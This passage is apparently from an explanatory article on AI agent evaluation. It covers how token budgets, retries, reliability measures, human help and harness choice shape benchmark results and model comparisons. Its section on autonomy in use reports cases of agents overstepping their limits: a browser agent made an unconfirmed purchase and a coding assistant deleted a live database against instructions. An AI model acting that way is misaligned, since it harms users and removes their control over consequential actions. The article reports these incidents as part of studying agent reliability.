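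AISI keeps its cap at 2.5 million tokens partly to postpone this problem. A logistic fit estimates the horizon from the task length at which success starts to fall, so it needs some failures on long tasks. AISI says that without the cap, models succeed so often on its short cyber tasks that horizons can't be calculated. The low cap and a simple harness produce enough failures to rank the models, and keeping both constant makes new results comparable with old ones.

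AISI acknowledges that the low-cap series understates what the models can do. It probably understates the pace of progress too. A low-cap series is useful for comparing models under the same restriction, but judging what a model could do in practice also requires the high-cap estimate.

Even the low cap of 2.5 million tokens now produces few failures on the longest tasks. GPT-5.5 solved five of the six longest tasks on every attempt with the cap, and all six on every attempt without it. Lowering the cap further would produce more failures, but the results would increasingly differ from how the models perform in normal use. Longer tasks are a better remedy, but they are expensive to test at an adequate budget. If each run used 1 billion tokens, as the longest MirrorCode runs did, five runs on each of 20 tasks would use 100 billion. At $1 per million tokens, testing a single model would cost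 $100,000.

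## Holding reliability and autonomy fixed while the budget varies

When AISI compared horizons at 2.5 million and 50 million tokens, it kept the reliability threshold at 80% and gave agents the same correctness feedback, so the longer horizons came from the larger budget. An evaluator can always change the budget alone, but budget, reliability and human help can partly replace one another. Repeated attempts use more tokens to make success more likely, and a hint from a person can save an agent a long search. If a comparison changes the budget and one of the other two together, nobody can tell which of them changed the result.

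### What retries can buy

An agent that succeeds on 30% of its attempts at a task has a pass@5 of 1 − 0.7^5, or 83%, if the attempts are independent and a perfect checker recognises a right answer. The agent then passes an 80% reliability threshold at up to five times the budget of a single attempt, although its success rate per attempt is still 30%.

METR's July note on capability metrics describes a scale for such gains, the "number of nines", which is −log₁₀ of the failure probability. A 90% success rate is one nine and 99% is two. Each retry multiplies the failure probability by the same factor, so the number of nines grows in proportion to the number of attempts. If each attempt has a 30% chance of success, it adds 0.155 nines, and reaching 99% takes 13 attempts.

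The pass@k formula applies to a single task, so *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling* (2025) defines p separately for each prompt. Using a benchmark's average success rate as p can give a badly wrong answer. The three invented agents below all succeed on 30% of attempts, so with one $10 attempt per task, each costs $33 per success. The last column assumes up to five attempts per task, stopping at the first success.

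| How success is spread across tasks | At least one success in five | Success on all five | Cost per success with retries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% chance on every task | 83% | 0.2% | $33 |
| 50% chance on six tasks in ten, none on the rest | 58% | 1.9% | $54 |
| Certain success on three tasks in ten, none on the rest | 30% | 30% | $127 |

If 40% of tasks are impossible for the agent, five attempts raise its success rate only to 58%, and more attempts cannot raise it above 60%. For a given average success rate, any variation between tasks lowers the chance that at least one attempt succeeds and raises the chance that they all do.

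Real benchmarks show this ceiling. Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* describes 32 runs of GPT-5, at a medium reasoning setting, on FrontierMath. As runs were added, the share of problems solved at least once grew more and more slowly and seemed to be heading for a limit below 50%. Pooling the runs of many models raised the share to 57%. These figures are out of date because newer models can solve more, but the curve still illustrates how gains level off when some tasks are out of reach.

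The difference matters most when success is rare. *On LLM Math Capabilities* (Rybin, 2026) estimates that GPT-5.5 Pro solves minor open mathematics problems 0.4% of the time in one attempt. If every such problem had a 0.4% chance, 1,000 attempts at each would solve 98% of them. If the model instead solves 0.4% of the problems every time and the rest never, the extra attempts would add nothing. Rybin thinks the second case is closer to the truth but says more experiments are needed.

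Whether a task counts as impossible for an agent also depends on how long each attempt may be. *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026) proposes a measure, PASS@(k,T), that varies the number of attempts, k, separately from the number of rounds of tool use allowed in each attempt, T. With no rounds, the agent has to answer from what the model learned in training. If success has stopped rising with k but still rises with T, the agent needs longer attempts rather than more of them. A success rate that levels off at 60% with retries may therefore rise further when the evaluator raises the budget per attempt.

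### When the checker is missing or makes mistakes

Without a checker, picking one of five answers at random is no better than making one attempt. Taking a vote can help or hurt, depending on whether the agent's wrong answers agree. On yes-or-no questions, where all wrong answers are the same, an agent with a 30% chance of getting each question right reaches a correct majority only 16% of the time. If every wrong answer is different, choosing the most common answer and breaking ties at random raises the same agent's success rate to 54%.

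A checker that makes mistakes gives results in between. Suppose it accepts every right answer but also one wrong answer in ten, and the agent stops when the checker accepts something. If each attempt has a 30% chance of being right and the agent gets up to five attempts, the user gets a right answer 73% of the time, a wrong one 17% of the time and nothing in the other 10%. Even unlimited attempts would give a right answer only 81% of the time. On a task the agent can't solve at all, there is a 41% chance that the checker accepts a wrong answer within five attempts. Extra budget then makes the system look more productive while it produces more errors. METR recommends reporting both how often an agent answers and how often it is right when it does.

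### Succeeding every time

A company that uses an agent to process refunds needs it to succeed on every request, so the chance of one success in several attempts is of little use. The measure for this purpose is pass^k, the probability that all k attempts succeed. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) gives a way to estimate it from m runs per task, of which c succeed:

pass^k = average over tasks of C(c, k) / C(m, k)

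Here C(c, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs from c. If an agent solves a task in three of five runs, there are ten possible pairs of runs. Both runs succeed in three of those pairs, so pass^2 is 30%. At least one succeeds in nine, so pass@2 is 90%. The same paper criticizes the many studies that report only the success rate for one attempt, often from a single run, which gives neither pass^2 nor pass@2.

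Li, Ko and colleagues (2026), in *One Success Isn't Reliability*, measured both on 507 business tasks, such as changing a booking or updating an insurance claim. Each agent made 20 attempts at every task, talking to a simulated customer and changing records in a database. A program then checked whether the agent had made all the required changes and no others.

GPT-6 Astra and Kimi-K3 had almost the same average success rate, at 58.3% and 57.4% of attempts, but GPT-6 Astra was much more consistent. It solved 46.9% of the tasks on all 20 attempts, compared with 17.6% for Kimi-K3. On the tasks each model did not always solve, GPT-6 Astra succeeded about 21% of the time and Kimi-K3 about 48%. Kimi-K3 also solved 93.9% of the tasks at least once, so a user with a good checker could gain a lot from giving it more attempts. GPT-6 Astra is the safer choice for a user who gets only one attempt. Claude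 Opus 5 had the highest average, succeeding on 66.5% of attempts, and solved 47.5% of the tasks every time.

Even 20 successes in 20 runs of a task do not prove that an agent is highly reliable. Its true failure rate could still be as high as about 14%. An agent with a 97% success rate would have a 54% chance of a perfect record, so claims of 99% reliability need many more runs.

Retries would also be harder to use in a real business than in these tests, because Li and colleagues restored the database before every attempt. Without that reset, a failed attempt may already have refunded the wrong order, and the next attempt would start with that refund in place. On average across 14 models, about 10% of failures involved changes that went through but left the records in the wrong state. Many failed runs also ended normally after valid actions, so the customer might not notice that anything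 had gone wrong.

If a failed attempt does no harm and a good checker exists, the user can treat several attempts as a single run that uses more tokens. An agent with a 30% chance of success per attempt on every task has a 0.2% chance of completing five tasks in a row with one attempt at each. With up to five checked attempts per task, the chance is 40%. An evaluator who reports such a result should count the tokens used in all the attempts.

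### Why runs of the same task differ

In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) ran 15 models released from early 2024 to mid-2026 five times on each task in two benchmarks. They used GAIA, a set of 165 research and reasoning tasks for a general assistant, and 26 customer-service tasks from τ-bench, chosen because earlier researchers had found errors in many of the rest. The team turned off random sampling where the model allowed it, but results still varied.

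The study measured consistency on each task as (2q − 1)², where q is the share of runs that succeed. This equals 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, 0.36 if it succeeds in four runs out of five, and 0.04 if it succeeds in three out of five. Consistency was low for all the models, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. An overall reliability score, which also covered how well agents handled rephrased instructions and predicted their own success, improved only slightly over 24 months of releases.

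Token use also varied widely between runs of the same task, especially on GAIA. For most models, it became less predictable as tasks got harder. Under a token cap, this variation makes an agent less reliable. If half of an agent's successful runs on a task need more than 2 million tokens, a 2-million-token cap halves its success rate, even if the agent would always succeed without a cap. An evaluator who sees inconsistent results should check whether the failed runs reached the cap before concluding that the model is erratic.

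Without a checker, a user could in principle use the agent's own confidence to decide which tasks to rerun. Rabanser and colleagues asked agents to rate their confidence after each task. Recent models' average confidence was closer to their average success rate than that of older models. But an agent that rates every answer at 70% and is right 70% of the time matches perfectly, and its ratings don't help a user decide which answers to trust. Ratings have become better at separating successes from failures on τ-bench but not noticeably on GAIA, where some of the newest models did worse than older ones. Retries guided by confidence are therefore most promising on structured tasks like those in τ-bench.

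### Reach, reliability and efficiency

A newer model can score higher at a fixed budget because it solves new tasks, solves the old ones more often, or needs fewer tokens. McFadyen and colleagues separated these gains for the six models in their main experiment and for the models in AISI's set of cyber tasks. They defined three measures:

- Reach is the share of tasks that a model "unlocks", which means solving them in at least two separate runs.
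- Reliability is the share of runs that succeed on the tasks a model has unlocked.
- Efficiency is the number of output tokens a model needs to solve a task it has unlocked.

For each benchmark, the team estimated how each measure changed with model generation, adjusting for task difficulty. In the table, a positive number for reach or reliability means newer models did better, and a negative number for efficiency means they used fewer tokens. Estimates marked "n.s." are not statistically distinguishable from zero.

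| Benchmark | Reach | Reliability | Efficiency (log tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI cyber tasks | +0.488 | +0.218 | −0.599 |
| TerminalBench | +0.248 | +0.146 | −0.174 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | +0.035 | +0.102 | −0.092 |
| FrontierMath | +0.631 | +0.605 | −0.165 (n.s.) |
| Humanity's Last Exam | +0.188 | +0.223 | +0.030 (n.s.) |
| HealthBench | +0.097 | +0.009 (n.s.) | −0.294 |

These coefficients are most useful for their direction and relative size, because the effect of generation also depends on task difficulty. Reach improved on all six benchmarks and reliability on five, while efficiency clearly improved on four. On the cyber tasks, TerminalBench, and FrontierMath, the gains in reach were significantly larger on harder tasks. McFadyen and colleagues conclude that progress has come mainly from reach and reliability. If so, giving an older model more tokens will often not be enough for it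 to match a newer one.

The team can measure a model's efficiency only on tasks it has solved. Newer models are therefore also measured on harder tasks, which may take more tokens and so hide an improvement in efficiency. To check, the team repeated the analysis using only tasks that every model had solved. The effect of model generation was similar on the four benchmarks where efficiency had improved, so the choice of tasks does not explain the main result.

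Reach and reliability also overlap. An agent with a 10% chance of solving a task in a single run has an 8% chance of unlocking it, which requires at least two successes in five runs. If its chance per run rises to 30%, its chance of unlocking the task rises to 47%. The increase would count largely as a gain in reach, although the agent could already solve the task occasionally. Both measures also depend on the token cap, because a task that needs more tokens than the cap allows will appear out of reach. AISI now reports both at different budgets for this reason.

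Newer models did better on average, but AISI found that they did worse than their predecessors on roughly 10% to 30% of tasks, depending on the test suite. A company that relies on an agent for a few specific jobs should retest the agent on those jobs when the model changes, even if the new model has a higher overall score.

The widespread gains in reliability seem to conflict with the small improvements that Rabanser and colleagues found, but differing definitions may explain much of the gap. Suppose an old model fails a task in all five runs and a new one solves it in three. McFadyen and colleagues would record a newly unlocked task, while Rabanser and colleagues' measure of consistency would fall from 1 to 0.04. Newer models can therefore succeed more often while their results on individual tasks remain hard to predict. The two teams also used different benchmarks, and McFadyen and colleagues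 counted a run as a success if any of its submissions was right.

### OpenAI's curve for a single problem

A capability curve for a benchmark mixes tasks of different difficulty, so a score of 50% could mean that an agent always solves half the tasks or that it solves every task half the time. A curve for one problem avoids this ambiguity. OpenAI (2026) published such a curve in May, after one of its internal models disproved a conjecture made about 80 years earlier by the mathematician Paul Erdős.

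The problem is to find the maximum number of pairs among n points in a plane that can be exactly one unit apart. Erdős conjectured that this maximum grows barely faster than n. The model found arrangements with at least n^(1+δ) such pairs for some fixed δ above zero, and the mathematician Will Sawin later showed that δ can be 0.014. After outside mathematicians checked the proof, OpenAI measured how often its models solved the problem with different amounts of test-time compute.

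The model succeeded about half of the time with the largest token budget, according to Understanding AI's *OpenAI’s math breakthrough played to AI’s strengths*. That is stronger evidence of the model's ability than a single proof, which could have been luck. If attempts are independent, two would give a 75% chance of at least one proof and five would give 97%. Someone would still have to find the correct proof among the attempts, and experts need time to check a new proof in advanced mathematics.

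Rybin compared OpenAI's curve with what retries would achieve and found that longer reasoning gained more. For example, if one run succeeds 20% of the time, doubling its tokens beats running it twice only if the longer run succeeds more than 36% of the time.

The proof was also cheap by Rybin's estimate. OpenAI released about 120 pages of summarised reasoning. Rybin assumes the full text was 20 times as long, which gives at most 1 to 2 million tokens, or up to about $100 at $50 per million. The estimate depends heavily on the factor of 20, and it leaves out failed runs. If half of the runs succeeded, each success would cost about $200, before paying anyone to check the results.

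The curve is weak evidence of how the model would do on other open problems. OpenAI had tried the model on a collection of Erdős problems and drew the curve for one the model had already solved. Measuring the success rate with new runs removes the luck of the first run but not the effect of choosing a problem the model had solved. In Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős*, five AI systems attempted open problems with a budget of $300 each. GPT-6 Astra solved 3% and the others solved none. None of them used the model behind OpenAI's curve, but the results show how a model could have a 50% success rate on one famous problem and a very low rate across a collection. Epoch AI describes announced solutions as "a numerator without a denominator", meaning that they are reported without the number of problems attempted.

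### Human help in place of tokens

Giving an agent more help in a test can also change its results. Help includes telling the agent whether an answer is right, giving it a hint, approving its actions and repairing its work afterwards. Each can save tokens, because a person does something the agent would otherwise have to do itself or fail to do.

Soon after OpenAI's announcement about the Erdős problem, the mathematician Xiao Ma found that the publicly available GPT-5.5 could also disprove the conjecture if given a small hint, according to Understanding AI. Part of the difficulty was finding the right approach, since the proof uses algebraic number theory on a question about points in a plane. Rybin lists trying different approaches as one way to use a larger budget. If an agent has to try ten approaches that each take the same number of tokens, and a person can name the right one, the hint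 replaces 90% of the search.

General encouragement in a prompt counts as part of the harness rather than as human help, because it requires no knowledge of the problem and anyone can reuse it. For example, Scientific American's *ChatGPT just proved another 50-year-old math conjecture* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol proved the cycle double cover conjecture after a prompt that told it not to give up. A hint about algebraic number theory, by contrast, counts as help because the person giving it has done part of the work.

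Some help gives an agent information it couldn't get by using more tokens. In Li and colleagues' tests, the simulated customer knows facts that the agent needs but reveals them only when asked. An agent that never asks which order to refund can't work it out by reasoning longer. The customer follows the same rules for every model, which keeps the level of help comparable.

The cost of a run must include any human help. Suppose an agent working alone uses $20 in tokens per run and succeeds 60% of the time. With $25 of a person's time to steer it, the success rate rises to 90%.

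| | Agent alone | Agent with steering |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens | $20 | $20 |
| Human time | $0 | $25 |
| Success rate | 60% | 90% |
| Cost per success | $33 | $50 |

An agent working alone costs less per success than one with steering, even though steering makes each run more reliable. If attempts are independent and checking is free, an agent allowed up to three attempts succeeds 94% of the time at an average cost of $31, compared with 90% for $45 with steering.

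This result changes if failures come from tasks that the agent can never do alone. Retries would then leave the success rate at 60%, and only steering could raise it. The extra 30 percentage points would cost $25 per run, or $83 per additional success. Steering is therefore worthwhile if a failure costs the user more than $83.

The cost of checking results can also change which method is cheaper. If every unaided run needs a $15 review, each success costs $58. A person who steered the work may already know whether it succeeded, in which case each success with steering still costs $50. The two methods cost the same when a review costs $10. METR's note cites GDPval, a benchmark of professional work, as an example of this fuller accounting. GDPval's measures of speed and cost take into account how well the model does, as well as running it, having an expert review the result, and redoing the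 work where necessary.

### Autonomy in use

How reliable an agent needs to be depends on which of its errors a person can catch. Rabanser and colleagues argue that a 90% success rate with unpredictable failures can be good enough for an assistant but not for an agent that works alone. They say coding assistants are widely used partly because programmers review the code before it takes effect. Many customer-service chatbots have no reviewer, so every error reaches the customer.

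Approvals mainly reduce the harm from mistakes. An agent that takes 20 consequential actions in a run and gets each one right 99% of the time will complete the run without an error 82% of the time. A person who catches four out of five bad actions before they take effect raises this to 96%. If each approval takes a minute, that person spends 20 minutes per run reviewing actions. Someone who approves actions without reading them will catch far fewer bad ones.

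A product's actual autonomy level can differ from its intended one. Rabanser and colleagues cite a case in which OpenAI's Operator, an agent that uses a web browser, made a purchase without the user's confirmation. In another, Replit's coding assistant deleted a company's live database despite instructions not to. These incidents show that approval rules can fail, but not how often. The team also cites an Anthropic survey of more than 80,000 people, in which unreliability, including the effort of checking results, was the most frequently mentioned concern about AI.

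A rule such as "answer the agent's questions" may not keep autonomy fixed across budgets, because longer runs leave time for more questions and so can receive more help. The evaluator can limit the human time per run, or keep the rule and report the minutes used at each budget. The evaluator should also record hints separately from approvals, since ten minutes of mathematical advice may change a result far more than ten minutes of approving actions.

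### One agent under eight sets of conditions

The table below shows invented time horizons for one agent at two token budgets, two reliability thresholds and two levels of autonomy. In the rows with help, a person answers the agent's questions for up to 15 minutes per run, which corresponds to Feng and colleagues' "consultant" level.

| Budget per run | Human help | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
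| 2 million tokens | None | 2 hours | 25 minutes |
| 2 million tokens | Up to 15 minutes | 5 hours | 1 hour 15 minutes |
| 20 million tokens | None | 5 hours | 1 hour |
| 20 million tokens | Up to 15 minutes | 8 hours | 2 hours 30 minutes |

A "five-hour horizon" could describe this agent with a small budget and some help, or with ten times the tokens and no help. Comparing the 50% horizon at 2 million tokens with the 80% horizon at 20 million, both without help, would wrongly suggest that the larger budget halves the agent's ability. At the 50% threshold, the larger budget and the human help each multiply the two-hour horizon by 2.5, but together they multiply it by only four, because some of the person's answers save work the agent could have done itself with the larger budget.

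## Comparing models at equal budgets

Two capability curves can differ in height, in steepness and in where they flatten, so the budget at which an evaluator compares two models can decide which one looks better. Suppose model A scores 50% with 1 million tokens per task and gains 5 percentage points each time the budget doubles. Model B scores 40% with 1 million tokens and gains 9 points per doubling. If x is the budget in millions of tokens, their scores are

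A: s(x) = 50 + 5 × log₂(x)

B: s(x) = 40 + 9 × log₂(x)

At 1 million tokens, B scores 10 points below A, but it gains 4 points on A with each doubling of the budget. Both score 62.5% after 2.5 doublings, at about 5.7 million tokens. At 16 million tokens, B leads by 6 points.

If B's tokens cost three times as much, a fixed budget buys a third as many of them. B loses 1.58 doublings, which adds 14.3 points to its deficit. It then has to make up 24.3 points at 4 points per doubling, so it overtakes A only at a budget that would buy about 67 million A tokens. The threefold price difference moves the crossing almost twelvefold because the curves approach each other slowly.

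### Five ways to reduce a curve to a number

METR's July note on capability metrics describes five ways to compare agents without reference to humans. The table applies them to agents A and B, with A's tokens priced at $1 per million and B's at $3.

| Measure | Formula | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score at a fixed budget | s(x) at a chosen x | 50% at 1 million tokens, 70% at 16 million | 40% at 1 million tokens, 76% at 16 million |
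| Score at the plateau | s(x) where the slope falls below a chosen level | 64%, at 7.2 million tokens | 73%, at 13 million tokens |
| Budget for a fixed score | smallest x at which s(x) reaches the target | 16 million tokens ($16) for 70% | 10 million tokens ($30) for 70% |
| Returns to budget | points gained per doubling | 5 | 9 |
| Score net of cost | highest value of s(x) − cost(x)/v | 57 if a success is worth $100, 74 if $1,000 | 46 if a success is worth $100, 76 if $1,000 |

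Most benchmarks report each model's score at a fixed budget. That is enough to compare two models when both curves flatten well below that budget, but the curves for A and B are still rising there, so which model scores higher depends on the budget chosen.

An evaluator who wants to know what each model can do when tokens are plentiful can compare scores at the plateau, but needs a rule for where the plateau starts. The table places it where the gain falls to 1 point per extra million tokens. A and B both reach that threshold because each doubling takes twice as many tokens as the last. They would never reach a plateau defined in points per doubling, because their gains per doubling never shrink. The table's rule compares A at 7.2 million tokens with B at 13 million, so the budgets are not equal.

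The budget needed to reach a fixed score is useful for tracking how quickly a given ability comes to require fewer tokens, but the ratio between two models' budgets can vary with the score chosen. A needs 0.86 times as many tokens as B to reach 60%, 1.6 times as many to reach 70%, and 2.9 times as many to reach 80%. The ratio would be constant if, for example, a new model did the same work as an old one with a quarter of the tokens, since its curve would then be the old curve shifted to the left. METR sees some reason to expect the ratio to vary for real models too, because new generations often reach scores that an older model could hardly have reached at any budget. The size of an "efficiency gain" would then depend on the target score.

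The table gives returns to budget, the measure described earlier for curves still rising at the cap, as points gained per doubling of budget. If score and budget follow a power law, the better measure is elasticity, the percentage rise in score for each 1% rise in budget. No rising curve has both a constant gain per doubling and a constant elasticity, and some have neither. Slope also doesn't show how high the scores are. A model that climbs from 2% to 11% with one doubling has the same slope as one that climbs from 80% to 89%.

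The score net of cost subtracts the cost of the tokens from the value of the successes. In the formula, v is the dollar value of one percentage point, so v is $1 if a success is worth $100. At that value, the best budget for A is $7.21 per task, which yields a score of 64% and a net score of 57, so a user would be equally happy with a free agent that scored 57%. The best budget for B is $12.98, which yields a net score of 46. If a success is worth $1,000, larger budgets pay for themselves and B moves ahead. The measure compares each model at its own best budget, but someone has to decide what a success is worth, and the ranking can change with that decision or with token prices.

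### Crossings in real tests

Benchmarks with real agents show the same reversal. *APEX-Accounting* (Benchek, Bennett and colleagues, 2026) tested five models as agents on 160 bookkeeping tasks, such as reconciling accounts, with caps of $1, $5, $10 and $50 per task. Each answer's score was the share of experts' criteria it met. Here are the two models whose curves differ most.

| Model | Score with $1 cap | Score with $50 cap | Average spending with $50 cap |
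|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 11.8% | 55.2% | $32.36 |
| Muse Spark 1.1 | 47.2% | 51.9% | $5.25 |

Muse Spark led Fable 5 by 35 points at a budget of $1 and trailed it by 3 at $50. Fable 5's curve was much steeper, largely because $1 bought so few tokens that it scored zero on 38.8% of the tasks. Its lead at $50 cost an extra $27 per run, or about $8 for each additional percentage point. The exact budget at which Fable 5 overtakes Muse Spark depends on how the team converted dollars into tokens, which it did at list prices, assuming 90% input tokens and 10% output tokens.

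The researchers compared each model's scores on the same tasks across all the caps. This avoids the mistake, described earlier for software tasks, of blaming extra tokens for the failures of runs that used many tokens. Under any one cap, models tended to score lower on tasks where they used more tokens, but raising the cap raised their scores.

Some changes in which model leads happen because the token cap cuts answers short. In *Who Thinks Best Depends on How Long You Let Them*, Guedes de Souza and Panisson (2026) tested four openly released models with caps from 64 to 4,096 tokens per answer. On grade-school mathematics, LLaMA-3.3 70B led GPT-OSS 20B by 62.4% to 48.6% at 256 tokens, but GPT-OSS led from 512 tokens on. The leading model also changed with the budget on competition mathematics and graduate-level science, though the last change on each was too small to rule out chance.

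Answers cut off by the token limit counted as wrong, and models hit the limit at very different rates. With a limit of 4,096 tokens, Qwen-3 32B was cut off on 59.7% of the science questions, compared with 0.5% for LLaMA-3.3 70B. On competition mathematics with the same limit, GPT-OSS scored highest overall, but Qwen-3 did best on the questions that all four models finished. Those questions are probably easier than average, so the second ranking is also biased. Guedes de Souza and Panisson take the first ranking to show which model is best within the budget, and the second to show which is best when it has enough tokens to finish. These are small models answering single questions, with budgets thousands of times smaller than an agent's, so the result shows how a ranking can change with the budget but not how often this happens among agents.

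The gap between two models can also change a lot without changing their ranking. *Claw-Eval* (2026) measured how often two models succeeded on all three attempts at general agent tasks. From the lowest reasoning setting to the highest, Gemini 3.1 Pro rose from 32.3% to 55.9%, while GPT-5.4 rose from 57.8% to 60.2%. GPT-5.4 led at every setting, but its lead shrank from 25.5 points to 4.3. The models also used different numbers of tokens at the same setting. GPT-5.4 scored higher on its lowest setting, with about 2,400 output tokens per run, than Gemini did on its highest, with about 4,300.

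### GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5

OpenAI research scientist Noam Brown argued in *Implications of Large-Scale Test-Time Compute*, a 2026 talk at the machine-learning conference ICML, that single-number benchmarks hide trends in capability and safety. Brown's main example is the release of GPT-5.5. The results table OpenAI published with the model showed modest gains over GPT-5.4 on several tests, including the cybersecurity benchmark CyberGym (81.8% against 79.0%) and the web research benchmark BrowseComp (84.4% against 82.7%). The gain was larger on the hardest tier of FrontierMath (35.4% against 27.1%).

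In the No Priors interview *Why Traditional Benchmarks Fail Modern AI Models* (2026), Brown recalled that the table made people doubt for a few hours that GPT-5.5 was much better than GPT-5.4, until they tried it. At maximum settings, GPT-5.4 thinks for much longer than GPT-5.5, so the table compared an old model that had used a lot of computation with a new one that had used less. Brown says GPT-5.5 is a substantial improvement when both models think for the same amount of time.

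Suppose an old model scores 79% with its maximum budget of 40 million tokens, and a new one scores 82% with its maximum of 10 million. If the old model gains 5 points each time its budget doubles, it would have scored 69% with 10 million tokens. The new model's lead is therefore 3 points when each model uses its maximum budget and 13 points when both use 10 million tokens.

The argument works only if the old model's curve is still rising. If it had flattened at 10 million tokens, the gap would be 3 points by either method, and the new model's advantage would lie entirely in its lower token use. McFadyen and colleagues found that GPT-5.4's curve was still rising at the cap on TerminalBench and AISI's cyber tasks but was flat on HealthBench. Brown's explanation is therefore plausible for long tasks with tools but less plausible for short medical answers. The account of GPT-5.5 comes from its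 developer, which also says the model often needs fewer tokens.

People often suggest to Brown that GPT-5.5 should think for as long as GPT-5.4, or that both should run until they plateau. Brown replies that with a reasonable harness, recent models can keep improving on some benchmarks for weeks, so nobody can wait for the plateau. The remaining options are to set an explicit budget in tokens, money or time, or to plot the whole curve of score against budget. Brown's Stanford lecture *RL for LLMs* (2026) recommends plotting the curve.

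Comparing systems at equal budgets also shows when extra computation has inflated a score. A developer can run a model five times, have a judge pick the best answer, and announce the result as a better system. Brown warns that such a system may be no better than the original model once both have the same amount of computation. If the system uses 5 million tokens in total, a fair comparison gives the original model 5 million tokens too, rather than 1 million.

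### Progress between generations at a fixed budget

A fixed budget can also separate progress in models from growth in token use. *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* (Folkerts et al., AISI, March 2026) tested seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026 on the simulated 32-step company network described earlier and on a simulated industrial control system with seven steps.

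With 10 million tokens on the company network, GPT-4o, the oldest model, completed an average of 1.7 of the 32 steps, while Opus 4.6, the newest, completed 9.8. Each new generation did better than the one before at the same budget. Raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%, with no sign of a plateau. The 59% must be relative to the starting score, since a gain of 59 percentage points would be 19 more steps, and the best single run of any model completed only 22.

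Eighteen months of progress multiplied the average score by almost six at a fixed budget, while ten times the tokens multiplied it by at most 1.6. Even if GPT-4o gained 59% from every tenfold increase in budget, it would need about 6,000 times as many tokens to match Opus 4.6, or some 60 billion per run. In practice, it would probably never reach that score. When a model can't reach a given score at any budget, we can still compare models by their scores at the same budget, but not by the budget each needs to reach that score.

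METR quotes the team's explanation that newer models make faster progress with their first tokens, which suggests greater efficiency, and continue past points where older models stall, which suggests deeper specialist skill. Results also differed between the two networks. On the industrial system, the newest models averaged only 1.2 to 1.4 of the seven steps and never completed more than three, so a comparison there would have shown little difference between generations at any budget tested.

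Folkerts and colleagues estimated that the best run on the company network covered about 6 of the 14 hours a human expert would need for the whole exercise. AISI has since estimated that the whole exercise would take roughly 20 hours. The new estimate does not affect the comparison between models, which uses steps completed, but it is a reason to use steps rather than human hours when comparing results from different dates.

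### When an equal budget is unfair

An equal token cap favours models whose answers usually fit within it. *On the Token Value Inequality in Efficient Reasoning* (2026) tested six models on mathematics problems with no effective limit. Gemini 3 Flash used 4,844 tokens per answer on average and Qwen 3.6 Plus used 18,099. The researchers then calculated what each model would have scored under caps from 1,000 to 32,000 tokens, and the scores of the models that used the most tokens held up worst. An 8,000-token cap would leave a Gemini answer of average length intact but cut off a Qwen answer of average length before halfway. Because the caps were applied after the models had answered, some models might have written less if they had been told about them.

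Whether this is unfair depends on the purpose of the test. A company that will pay for only 8,000 tokens should rank the models with that limit. But the ranking would partly measure brevity, so someone asking which model could solve harder problems shouldn't use it.

A token cap may barely lower a model's score even if the model often reaches it. In *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026), a joint testing exercise, a much larger budget barely improved "Model E's" success rate on Cybench, even though Model E regularly used up its tokens. The cap had appeared to favour "Model F", which rarely used up its tokens.

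On their data-labelling benchmark, Sonthalia and colleagues removed the token cap for runs that had reached it. Some agents improved substantially, so the cap had hidden part of their ability, but for most the main shortfall remained. One agent had declared its task complete after 49 answers, with nearly 4.95 million tokens left. The researchers regard managing a budget as an ability in its own right, which is reasonable for agents that will work under limits. An evaluator interested in the ability to do the task itself should also report results without the cap.

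Removing a token cap can also bias results. When Benchek and colleagues compared unlimited tokens with a visible 5-million-token limit, all three models they tested scored slightly higher with the limit. They think that seeing the remaining budget pushed the models to settle on an answer, while models without a limit kept exploring after finding their best one.

Identical settings can put one model at a disadvantage even when token budgets are equal. On ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of interactive puzzles, OpenAI found that GPT-5.6 Sol scored about three times as high, with a sixth of the output tokens, when the harness kept the model's earlier reasoning and used compaction. A comparison in a harness without those features would have understated the model's ability because of the setup.

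Models given equal limits on something other than tokens can still use very different numbers of tokens. In *Can AI Agents Learn Their Way to the Top?* (2026), agents competed at writing game-playing programs, with the same limits on practice matches. GPT-6 Sol used 260 million tokens and Qwen 3.8 used 1,454 million. GPT-6 Sol won four gold medals to Qwen's three, so accounting for token use would widen its advantage. For a different pair of models, doing so could reverse the ranking.

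### A wide range shared by all models

The usual remedy is to test every model over the same wide range of budgets, as McFadyen and colleagues recommend for tracking trends and setting safety thresholds. The results then show the strengths of concise models at low budgets and of models that explore at length at high budgets. They also indicate what different users could do, from people with little money to well-funded groups. In the accounting test, a range from $1 to $50 showed both Muse Spark's value at a low price and Fable 5's higher score.

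The range of budgets should start where the model that needs the fewest tokens begins to succeed, and continue until every curve has flattened or the evaluator's money runs out. AISI is working on a related standard, the "minimum informative budget", which it checks by seeing whether the set of tasks a model can solve has stopped growing. In a comparison, the range has to meet that standard for the model that needs the most tokens. If one curve is still rising at the top of the range and the other is flat, the gap between them could change at a larger budget.

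When curves cross, the evaluator should say which model leads over which part of the range and give the crossing as an interval, because crossings are hard to locate. The gap between A and B shrinks by only 4 points each time the budget doubles, so a 4-point error in the gap moves the estimated crossing by a factor of two, from 5.7 million tokens to 2.8 million or 11.3 million. Errors of that size are common. On 100 tasks with one run each, a score near 50% has a standard error of 5 points. Running both models several times on the same tasks narrows the interval because differences in task difficulty then largely cancel out.

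## Comparing harnesses at equal budgets

A harness can raise a model's score by organising its work better or by making it use more tokens. Suppose a model scores 50% in a simple harness with 2 million tokens per task and 58% in an elaborate one with 8 million. If its score in the simple harness rises by 5 points each time the budget doubles, it would score 60% in that harness with 8 million tokens, slightly better than in the elaborate harness at the same budget.

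Sometimes the harness that uses fewer input tokens scores higher. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (Vats and Golev, 2026) cites TerminalBench results in which Opus 4.5 scored 57.8% in one harness with 3.9 million input tokens and 52.1% in another with 256.9 million.

### How a harness adds tokens

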